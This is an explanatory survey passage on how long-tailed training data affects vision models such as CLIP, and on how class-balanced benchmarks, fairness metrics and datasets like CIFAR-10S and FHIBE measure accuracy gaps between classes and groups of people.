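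Parashar and colleagues compared the rarest 20% of classes, which they call the tail, with the other 80%. They used OpenCLIP models of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on the larger LAION-2B.

| Training data | Tested on | Head | Tail | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ImageNet | 64.8% | 55.2% | 9.6 |
| LAION-2B | ImageNet | 68.0% | 61.0% | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M | Average of nine datasets | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 |
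| LAION-2B | Average of nine datasets | 68.6% | 58.4% | 10.2 |

Some of this gap arises because a class's name is rare in the training captions, even though its images are not. For example, ImageNet calls one class "cash machine", a term that appears in LAION captions about a tenth as often as "ATM". When Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most common synonym, without retraining, the LAION-400M model's accuracy over the nine datasets rose by 4.4 points on the tail and 2.1 on the head.

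Udandarao and colleagues studied ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. On average, performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log10(frequency)

For example, if b were 5 points, going from 100 to 1,000 images of a concept would add 5 points, and the next 5 points would take another 9,000 images. The bird experiment showed similar diminishing returns.

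They also tested whether the trend arises only because some training images look like the test images. The trend remained after they removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

The "Let It Wag!" test set contains 130,000 pictures spread evenly over 290 rare concepts. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for stronger models. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

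These results don't isolate the effect of frequency, because nobody changed the number of images of a concept while keeping everything else fixed. Many of the rare concepts are birds, snakes or aircraft models that closely resemble one another, so they would probably be harder than average even with more images. The two checks on the trend don't rule this out.

Parashar and colleagues found that GPT-4V and LLaVA, two chatbots that accept pictures, could not recognise a night snake, one of the ImageNet classes that appear least often on the web. Both systems date from 2023, so their failures are weak evidence about multimodal models in late 2026. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks more than 130 combinations of an image network and a language model, but their average scores do not separate common concepts from rare ones, so the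 ranking does not show whether newer models still struggle with rare concepts.

### Evidence that CLIP is less sensitive to frequency

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about CLIP. Across 41 public CLIP models, the ranking of ImageNet classes by accuracy was less correlated with their ranking by frequency than in supervised models, which learn from class labels. How often CLIP chose a class was also almost unrelated to how common the class was in its training data.

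To find out why, they trained CLIP and supervised models with the same type of network on the same pictures. Most of these experiments used 450,000 ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. Others used LAIONet, the version of ImageNet built from web captions. They found several contributing factors:

- **Fewer competing classes.** A supervised model compares each picture with all 1,000 classes, while a CLIP batch of 1,024 pictures contains only about 600 of them. When the researchers gave the supervised model a smaller random selection of classes at each step, its predictions depended much less on class frequency. Selections of about 100 classes worked best.
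- **Informative captions.** CLIP was more accurate and less sensitive to frequency with full Flickr texts than with captions that only named the class.
- **More data.** As they enlarged the training set from about 100,000 to 3.26 million LAIONet pictures, accuracy rose and sensitivity to frequency fell.
- **More varied pictures.** At the same dataset size, classes with more varied pictures made CLIP less sensitive to frequency.
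- **Other concepts.** CLIP also learns from captions about things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which a supervised model with a fixed list cannot use.

CLIP models trained on web images with the extremely long-tailed class frequencies of LAIONet were more biased than those trained on web images with class frequencies matched to the more balanced ImageNet.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the smaller selection of classes works because a rare class then competes with fewer common ones. In the bird experiment, however, having few images of a class did more harm than this competition, and changing the selection of classes does not add images.

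The researchers showed this limit in a more extreme test, cutting some classes to one training image or none. CLIP trained from scratch failed on those classes. It did much better with the original CLIP's text network, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. A supervised model performed similarly well when it used that network's class descriptions and a random selection of classes at each training step. Both improvements relied on knowledge learned from other data.

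The same idea helped DINO, which learns from images without labels or captions. DINO compares images with a set of learned reference points, which play a role similar to classes. Wen and colleagues trained it on LAIONet, kept its features fixed and tested them on 12 other datasets. Average accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 60.8% after training on ImageNet. Using a random quarter of the reference points at each training step raised the LAIONet accuracy to 60.0%.

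### Whether the two findings conflict

These studies mostly measure different things. Udandarao and colleagues average accuracy over concepts with similar frequencies, as do Parashar and colleagues in their plots. Wen and colleagues compare individual classes, whose accuracy varies widely even when they are equally common.

Averaging accuracy over groups of classes can make its correlation with class frequency much stronger. Suppose, hypothetically, that accuracy rises by 5 points with each tenfold increase in frequency, and that other causes make individual classes vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the frequencies have a standard deviation of one power of ten, the correlation between log frequency and accuracy is only about 0.2 for individual classes. Averaging groups of 100 similarly common classes removes most of the other variation and raises the correlation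 to about 0.9, even though the effect of frequency is still 5 points per tenfold increase.

Wen and colleagues found that models still did worse on average on the rarest classes, but results varied widely among those classes. By their count, 29 ImageNet classes appeared fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M. A CLIP model trained on that collection scored an average of 48% on these classes, with a range from 0% to 100%, and reached at least 50% on 12 of them. They counted by simple word matching, so the collection may contain more examples of some classes than they found.

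CLIP can be less sensitive to frequency than a supervised model and still do worse on rare concepts than on common ones. With OpenCLIP, the gap between common and rare ImageNet classes was 7 to 10 points, much smaller than the 57-point gap between many-shot and few-shot classes after standard training on ImageNet-LT. However, the two results involve different amounts of data and different definitions of the groups.

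How often a class appears in the training data probably explains only a small part of CLIP's uneven accuracy on ImageNet. One CLIP model was about 51 points more accurate on the easiest third of the classes than on the hardest third. Wen and colleagues found that when large CLIP models fail on a class, they can still tell it apart from most others and mainly confuse it with a few similar ones. More pictures would not help a model distinguish "sunglass" from "sunglasses", for example.

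Frequency seems to matter more for specialised subjects. Wen and colleagues found that even models trained on at least 400 million pairs remained sensitive to frequency when tested on bird species, flowers and satellite images. EntityNet's large advantage on iNaturalist species is consistent with this.

### Limiting the number of pictures per concept

OpenAI curated CLIP's original training data by searching the web for 500,000 words and phrases and keeping at most 20,000 picture–caption pairs for each. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) rebuilt this procedure with a similar list taken from Wikipedia and WordNet, and called their version MetaCLIP.

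They found 1.6 billion pairs whose captions contained at least one entry from the list. Just 3.2% of the entries accounted for 94.5% of all matches, while 114,000 entries had none. To reduce this imbalance, they select a pair through a given entry with probability

min(1, 20,000 / number of captions containing the entry)

The word "photo" appears in 54 million captions, so about one in 2,700 of them is selected for containing it. Each entry in a caption gives the image-caption pair a separate chance of selection, and one success is enough to keep the pair. A caption with both "photo" and a rare snake's name is certain to stay, because every caption with the rare name is selected.

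Xu and colleagues trained the same type of model on different versions of the data, always for 12.8 billion views of a pair. With 400 million pairs, the cap raised ImageNet accuracy from 60.8% to 65.5%. The capped set also did better than the whole pool, which is four times as large:

| Test | 400 million pairs, capped | 1.6 billion pairs, no cap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.5% | 61.9% |
| Bird species | 63.4% | 50.8% |
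| Aircraft models | 26.8% | 19.9% |
| Car models | 70.7% | 77.0% |
| Average of 26 tests | 58.2% | 56.6% |

This is good evidence that limiting common concepts can help at web scale, but the gain may not come only from better balance. The cap also removes many uninformative captions, such as "untitled photo", and favours captions that mention several entries. The drop on car models suggests that the cap also discards useful pictures of common things.

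The cap also doesn't produce a class-balanced dataset. It cannot add pictures of rare things, and Parashar and colleagues report that over half of the entries have fewer than 50 pairs. Common things can exceed the cap because they have several names, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", or because they appear in pictures selected for something else. Parashar and colleagues found that the accuracy of both CLIP and MetaCLIP still varied with concept frequency.

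Xu and colleagues also applied caps of 20,000 and 170,000 to a larger pool, which gave 1 billion and 2.5 billion pairs. A larger model scored 83.1% on bird species with the stricter cap and 80.1% with the looser one, but on car models the looser cap did better, with 88.7% against 86.5%. The ImageNet scores were almost equal (79.0% and 79.2%), so they barely reflected the differences on birds and cars.

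On small collections, the loss of data can outweigh the benefit of balance. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) applied MetaCLIP's method to CC3M, a collection of about three million image-text pairs, and kept half of them. A model trained on that half scored 12.9% on ImageNet, compared with 11.5% for one trained on a standard half-size set and 17.4% for one trained on the full collection.

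Balancing captions doesn't necessarily balance pictures, because a picture and its caption often differ in content. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) therefore proposes also clustering similar pictures and sampling from those clusters.

Work on satellite images suggests that the choice of pictures within each class can matter more than the balance between classes. *Less Is More* (2026) selected 1% of a satellite archive for training without labels. The selection mostly kept the archive's proportions of climates, soils and land cover types, although tree cover fell from 32% to 20%. Yet features learned from it did better than those learned from the full archive on nearly every test dataset. Satellite archives differ from captioned web images, so the result may not carry over to CLIP.

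### Balancing gender and occupation

A cap on concepts does not control who appears in the pictures. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested whether balancing by gender and occupation makes CLIP less biased. They trained more than 150 models, each on a billion picture–caption pairs, and measured two kinds of bias:

- Representation bias is a general preference for one gender. They measured it as the average difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman" over 8,000 ImageNet pictures, few of which show people.
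- Association bias is a link between gender and occupation, such as a higher probability of "nurse" for pictures of women than for pictures of men.

Their method gives each training pair a probability q of staying in the dataset. In the simplest case, s is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and y is 1 if the pair shows a given occupation and 0 if not. The method chooses q so that the averages of

q × (s − ½) and q × (s − ½) × y

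are both close to zero. Suppose the data contain 80 male and 20 female pilots. Keeping every woman and a quarter of the men would bring the second average to zero for pilots. In practice, the method kept about 90% of all pairs, so it lost far less data than the earlier experiment that balanced COCO and imSitu by gender.

Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mainly on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training, so a short period of training on balanced data at the end could correct most of it. Association bias instead changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, whether that came first or last.

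Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried to remove indirect links between gender and occupation, like the possible link through children in imSitu's cooking pictures. They balanced gender across a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further, especially in models with longer lists of features, but made the method less effective at correcting association bias. They suggest that the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

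Much of the association bias remained even in a stronger model. The test used SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, trained on ten billion examples from a collection with better-matched captions. Given one picture of a man and one of a woman, the model had to choose which person had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, the difference between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace pictures, so it still chose one gender about 65% of the time, down from 69%.

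Balancing had mixed effects on general performance. It improved image classification in the CLIP models but made them worse at matching pictures with captions. The researchers attribute both effects to the removal of pictures with people, which are rare in most classification benchmarks but make up over 40% of COCO, one of the two datasets they used to test caption matching. An ImageNet score alone would not have shown the harm to caption matching. The balanced SigLIP model did slightly better on both kinds of task, with ImageNet accuracy rising from 77.0% to 77.5%.

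## What a balanced benchmark can tell us about fairness

Researchers usually report an image model's accuracy on a test set with the same number of images in every class. This accuracy is a sound measure of how well the model recognises those classes on average. It doesn't show how often the model will be right in use, where some classes are more common than others, or whether the model works equally well for different groups of people.

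### The case for balanced test sets

As the example of dogs and otters showed, a model cannot score well on a balanced test set by ignoring rare classes, so researchers use balanced test sets even after long-tailed training. They can also measure accuracy on rare classes more precisely with a balanced test set than with an unbalanced one of the same size. If one image in a thousand shows a certain class, a test set of 10,000 images with natural proportions would contain only about ten images of that class. Researchers could still average the per-class accuracies, but the figures for rare classes would be very imprecise.

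### How the class mix changes accuracy

Suppose a model has a recall of 95% on an easy class and 60% on a hard class. On a balanced test set, its accuracy is the mean of the two, 77.5%. In use, its accuracy is

Σ π_k × r_k

where π_k is the share of users' images that belong to class k and r_k is the recall on that class. The table shows the result for three mixes. It also gives the precision of the answer "hard", or how often that answer is correct.

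| Share of images in the easy class | Overall accuracy | Precision of the answer "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 77.5% | 92.3% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 57.1% |
| 10% | 63.5% | 99.1% |

If the easy class makes up 90% of use, the balanced test understates overall accuracy by 14 points. It also greatly overstates how often the model is right when it labels an image "hard". The model mislabels only 5% of easy images, but easy images are so common that these errors make up over 40% of the images it labels "hard".

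The ResNet-50 that recognised every ostrich but only 16% of the screens scored 77.8% overall on ImageNet. If its recall for each class stayed the same, its accuracy in use could in principle be anywhere from 16% to 100%, depending on which classes people photograph.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Long-tailed Image Classification*, measured how much the class mix matters for models trained on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 100. (This is a different Fang from the one behind the layer-peeled model.) The researchers drew many test sets from the ordinary test images, each with a different most common class. If the classes are numbered from 1 to 10, the share of class c in a test set is proportional to

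100^(−|c − α| / 9)

where α sets the position of the peak. With α at 1, class 1 has 100 times as many images as class 10, as in the training set. With α at 5, class 5 is the most common and has about 13 times as many images as class 10.

| Training method | Balanced test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.7% | 45.7% | 89.3% | 14.6 |
| Balanced softmax with learned sampling | 77.3% | 61.4% | 92.8% | 10.3 |
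| BBN | 77.4% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 4.4 |
| PCL, a contrastive method | 84.4% | 82.1% | 89.7% | 2.7 |

BBN, which gradually shifts from ordinary to rebalanced sampling during training, scores almost the same on the balanced test as Ren and colleagues' version of balanced softmax. But BBN's worst result is ten points higher than that method's worst, and its best is seven points lower than that method's best. A developer who doesn't know what users will photograph might prefer BBN, while one who expects the same mix as in training might not.

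These tests need no labels beyond the class names. For a model that treats each image separately, developers don't need new test sets, because they can put the recalls from a balanced test into the formula above with any class mix. The calculation assumes that users' images of a class are as easy to recognise as the test images, which is often untrue.

### Differences between groups within a class

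Knowing the class mix does not help with differences inside a class. Suppose 90% of a class's images come from group A and 10% from group B, and the model is right on 95% of the first and 65% of the second. Its accuracy on the class is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%

A model that is 92% accurate for both groups gets the same score. Adding or removing images of other classes cannot reveal the 30-point gap, because the 92% depends only on images of this class.

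A class's accuracy can rise while the gap between its groups widens. If accuracy improves to 97% for group A and falls to 55% for group B, the class's accuracy rises to 92.8% and the gap grows to 42 points.

To find the gap, researchers need to know each image's group and have enough images from the smaller group. In an ImageNet class with 50 validation images, group B would have only five, so one image would change the group's measured accuracy by 20 points. In a CIFAR-10 class with 1,000 test images, group B would have 100, and chance would typically shift its measured accuracy by about five points.

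### Measures of gaps between classes

Pukowski and Osmani recommend reporting several measures of how recall differs between classes alongside the average. The table shows most of these measures, and two other common ones, calculated from the CIFAR-10 recalls that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues published for networks trained on a tenth of the data. It compares ordinary training with their method, which uses class-specific margins.

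| Measure | How to calculate it | Ordinary training | Class-specific margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | Average over classes | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Harmonic mean | Number of classes / Σ (1 / recall) | 77.0% | 81.5% |
| Worst-class accuracy | Lowest recall | 62.5% | 71.6% |
| Maximum gap | Highest minus lowest recall | 28.9 | 20.5 |
| Quantile gap | Average of the best two classes minus average of the worst two | 23.0 | 16.1 |
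| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the mean, with large distances counting more | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Median absolute deviation | Median distance from the median recall | 7.5 | 3.1 |

All the measures improve, which suggests that the method helps more than just the worst class. A method that improved accuracy only on cats would raise worst-class accuracy but barely change the median absolute deviation.

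The harmonic mean gives more weight to low recalls, but here it is less than a point below the ordinary mean. The two differ most when a class has a recall close to zero. With recalls of 95% and 5%, the ordinary mean is 50% and the harmonic mean is 9.5%. If any class has a recall of zero, as several ImageNet classes do with CLIP, the harmonic mean is also zero, whatever the recalls of the other 999 classes.

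These measures need only class labels, but they differ in how many images they need. Worst-class accuracy depends on a single class, and picking the lowest of many noisy scores makes the result look worse than it is. For a class with a recall of 80%, reducing the typical error to two points takes 400 test images, eight times as many as ImageNet has per class. The gap between the easy and hard thirds is less noisy because it averages over many classes, but researchers should use different images to sort the classes and to measure the gap. Noise also inflates the standard deviation, but researchers can estimate how much the noise adds and subtract it.

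### Measures of gaps between groups of people

Measures of group fairness need a group label for every test image as well as a class label. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, sort them by three criteria:

- **Independence:** the model gives each answer equally often in every group.
- **Separation:** among images of the same true class, the model gives each answer equally often in every group.
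- **Sufficiency:** among images with the same answer, the true classes occur in the same proportions in every group.

A class-balanced test set with group labels can measure separation, because this criterion compares groups on images of the same class. The other two criteria, independence and sufficiency, depend on how common each class is within each group, so their results on a balanced test may not hold in use.

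A model generally cannot meet all three. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both claims can be true when reoffending rates differ between the groups.

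Equalised odds, a common test of separation, compares two groups on every combination of true class and answer. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, use the largest difference:

max over y and y′ of | P(answer y′ | class y, group A) − P(answer y′ | class y, group B) |

In the example with groups A and B, the gap is at least 30 points. With more than two groups, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) subtracts the lowest group error rate from the highest, separately for false positives and false negatives.

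A smaller gap is not always an improvement. If a developer made the model worse for group A until its accuracy fell to 65%, the gap would disappear without helping group B. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) therefore also considers the accuracy of the worst-off group and whether a fairness method harms performance. In this example, worst-group accuracy would stay at 65%, showing no improvement for group B.

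Results for single traits can also hide poor accuracy for groups defined by a combination of traits, such as Black women, but testing these groups takes many more images. Testing each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with 400 images from each of four groups would take 1.6 million images, more than the ImageNet-1K training set contains.

### Whether a gap between ostriches and screens is unfair

Researchers disagree about whether "fairness" should cover object classes. Cui and colleagues, who call accuracy gaps between classes unfair, acknowledge that the word usually applies to traits such as gender, race and disability. The broader use dates back to at least 2020, when *To be Robust or to be Fair* and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues) both found that training networks to resist attacks widens the gaps between CIFAR-10's classes, and called this a fairness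 problem.

*GF-Score* (2026) applies the word to differences in how well a network withstands such attacks from class to class. On ImageNet, the class "cattail", a marsh plant, was the most robust in all five networks tested, and "viaduct" was the least robust in three.

Grazioso and colleagues use "bias" only in relation to people, defining it as a systematic and unfair tendency to disadvantage certain individuals or groups. Discrimination is a separate, legal concept. Under European Union law, a difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove discrimination, but it can require the accused party to show that it treated people equally.

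By this definition, a model that recognises ostriches better than screens is not unfair in itself, since neither is a person. The narrower definition is clearer, because it keeps us from counting better recognition of viaducts as progress on discrimination.

A class gap can still lead to unfairness if the errors affect some people more than others. Benz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose model is accurate on average but performs poorly on the class "human". Gaps between object classes can also affect people unequally. For example, a model that recognised gas stoves but not open-fire stoves would make more mistakes in poorer homes. Researchers therefore need to know whom the errors harm before they can judge whether a class gap is unfair, and neither CIFAR nor ImageNet records that.

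### CIFAR with planted biases

Some researchers work around the lack of group labels by deliberately adding a bias to CIFAR. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) introduces CIFAR-10S, which keeps 5,000 training images in each class but converts some of them to greyscale. In five classes, 95% of the images are in colour, and in the other five, 95% are greyscale. The classes are equal in size and half of all the images are in colour, but colour is still strongly correlated with class.

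A network trained on CIFAR-10S scored 89.0% on a test set of colour images, while one trained only on grey images scored 93.0%. The first network had learned to favour the five classes whose training images were mostly in colour whenever it saw a colour picture. Because the researchers introduced this bias themselves, they know that it caused the lower score. It is rarely possible to identify the cause this way with natural photographs.

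They then compared ways of correcting the bias, first on CIFAR-10S and then on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with labels such as "smiling", many of which are more common for one gender:

| Method | CIFAR-10S, accuracy | CelebA, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Showing rare combinations more often | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 83.8% | 71.9% |
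| Separate classifiers on shared features | 92.0% | 76.3% |

The last method trains one classifier for each group, such as colour and grey images, and adds up their scores. It was clearly the best on CIFAR-10S and also beat standard training on CelebA. Adversarial debiasing did worse than standard training on both. Showing rare combinations more often hardly helped on CIFAR-10S but gave the best result on CelebA. Wang, Qinami and colleagues explain that showing rare combinations more often works better when the groups look similar, the bias is milder and the dataset is large. A test with a planted bias can show that a method breaks a known link, but methods may rank differently on real photographs.

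Jung and colleagues found a similar mixture with CIFAR-10B. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two and distorted the images in two ways. Random noise stood for a sensitive trait such as sex, and a change in contrast stood for something that often goes with it, such as hair length. They wanted to know whether a model that gives the same answer when only the sensitive trait changes also treats the groups equally.

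Training networks to ignore the noise often did not make them fairer. On CIFAR-10B, it reduced the share of answers that changed with the noise from 17.9% to 2.1%, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 27.5 to 33.2 points because the networks relied more on contrast instead. The same method widened the gap on CelebA from 47.1 to 51.0 points, so this finding carried over to faces. The ranking of methods carried over less well. One combination of data balancing and this training had the second-smallest gap of 19 methods on CIFAR-10B but only the fourteenth-smallest on CelebA.

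Planted biases also tend to be much stronger than natural ones. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021), for example, each class of a dataset called Corrupted CIFAR-10 goes with one visual effect, such as frost, in all but 0.5% to 5% of its images. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, describe such biases with two measures:

- **Magnitude** is how far the class mix among images with a certain feature differs from the overall class mix. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are the same.
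- **Prevalence** is the share of images that have a feature whose magnitude is above a chosen threshold.

In CIFAR-10S, the magnitude of the bias is about 0.83 for both colour and grey. Every image is one or the other, so the prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is 100%. Kuang and colleagues report the same prevalence for the benchmarks with planted biases that they examined, but only 8% for COCO and 15% for the COMPAS data. In COCO, for example, skateboards are linked with men, but few pictures contain one.

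The difference matters because many methods for removing unlabelled biases depend on nearly every image having a biased feature. Kuang and colleagues found that existing methods failed on rarer or weaker biases, and proposed a correction.

None of these datasets can show harm to people, because mislabelling a grey truck harms nobody. Wang, Qinami and colleagues write that the analogy with gender "wears thin" because gender is more fluid than a choice between colour and grey and affects a picture in more complex ways. Success on CIFAR-10S also doesn't show that a model is free of other biases in the original photographs.

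### Datasets built for fairness testing

Other benchmarks contain images of people, labeled with the traits that matter for fairness. *Melange* (2026) contains 126,400 computer-generated images of 12,640 scenarios, covering seven demographic categories. It presents the same scenarios as text and as images to test whether a model that handles both becomes more biased when given an image. Generated images make such controlled comparisons easy, but they may lack real-life details that affect a model.

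Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) uses real photographs. According to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), it has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented and were paid. They reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so researchers don't have to guess these from appearance. Other labels describe hairstyle, pose, lighting, the camera and the position of body parts.

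FHIBE is not balanced, although its makers planned similar numbers for 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that younger people and those of African or Asian ancestry are over-represented. Unequal group sizes matter less here than in an overall score, because researchers can measure accuracy for each group separately. Small groups are a bigger problem, because combining age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. With nine images, chance typically shifts an accuracy of 80% by 13 points.

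To find the groups with the best and worst results, Xiang and colleagues therefore compared only groups with at least ten people. They also made the threshold for statistical significance stricter as the number of comparisons grew. With 50 groups, for example, there are 1,225 pairs, so the usual threshold of 0.05 would drop to about 0.00004. These precautions guard against false alarms but can miss real gaps in small groups.

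The extra labels help explain a gap as well as measure it. Three face-verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in hairstyles, which suggests making the models less sensitive to hair instead of just collecting more pictures of women.

The labels also helped investigate a conflict between two benchmarks. Models that detect people did better on darker skin tones in FHIBE but on lighter ones in FACET, an older dataset. For one model, the difference in FHIBE was no longer statistically significant among images that showed most of the body. Hidden body parts may therefore explain much of that difference, although using fewer images also makes any difference harder to detect.

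Such detail is expensive. Sony AI paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and kept just over a third of them. Checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to about $74 per published image, not counting the researchers' time. People in FHIBE tend to be closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the picture than people in web photographs, which may be why many models score higher on FHIBE.

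FHIBE's labels mostly describe people and their surroundings. Researchers can use them to test whether a model detects people equally well across groups, but not whether it recognises a stove or a bed equally well in those groups' homes.
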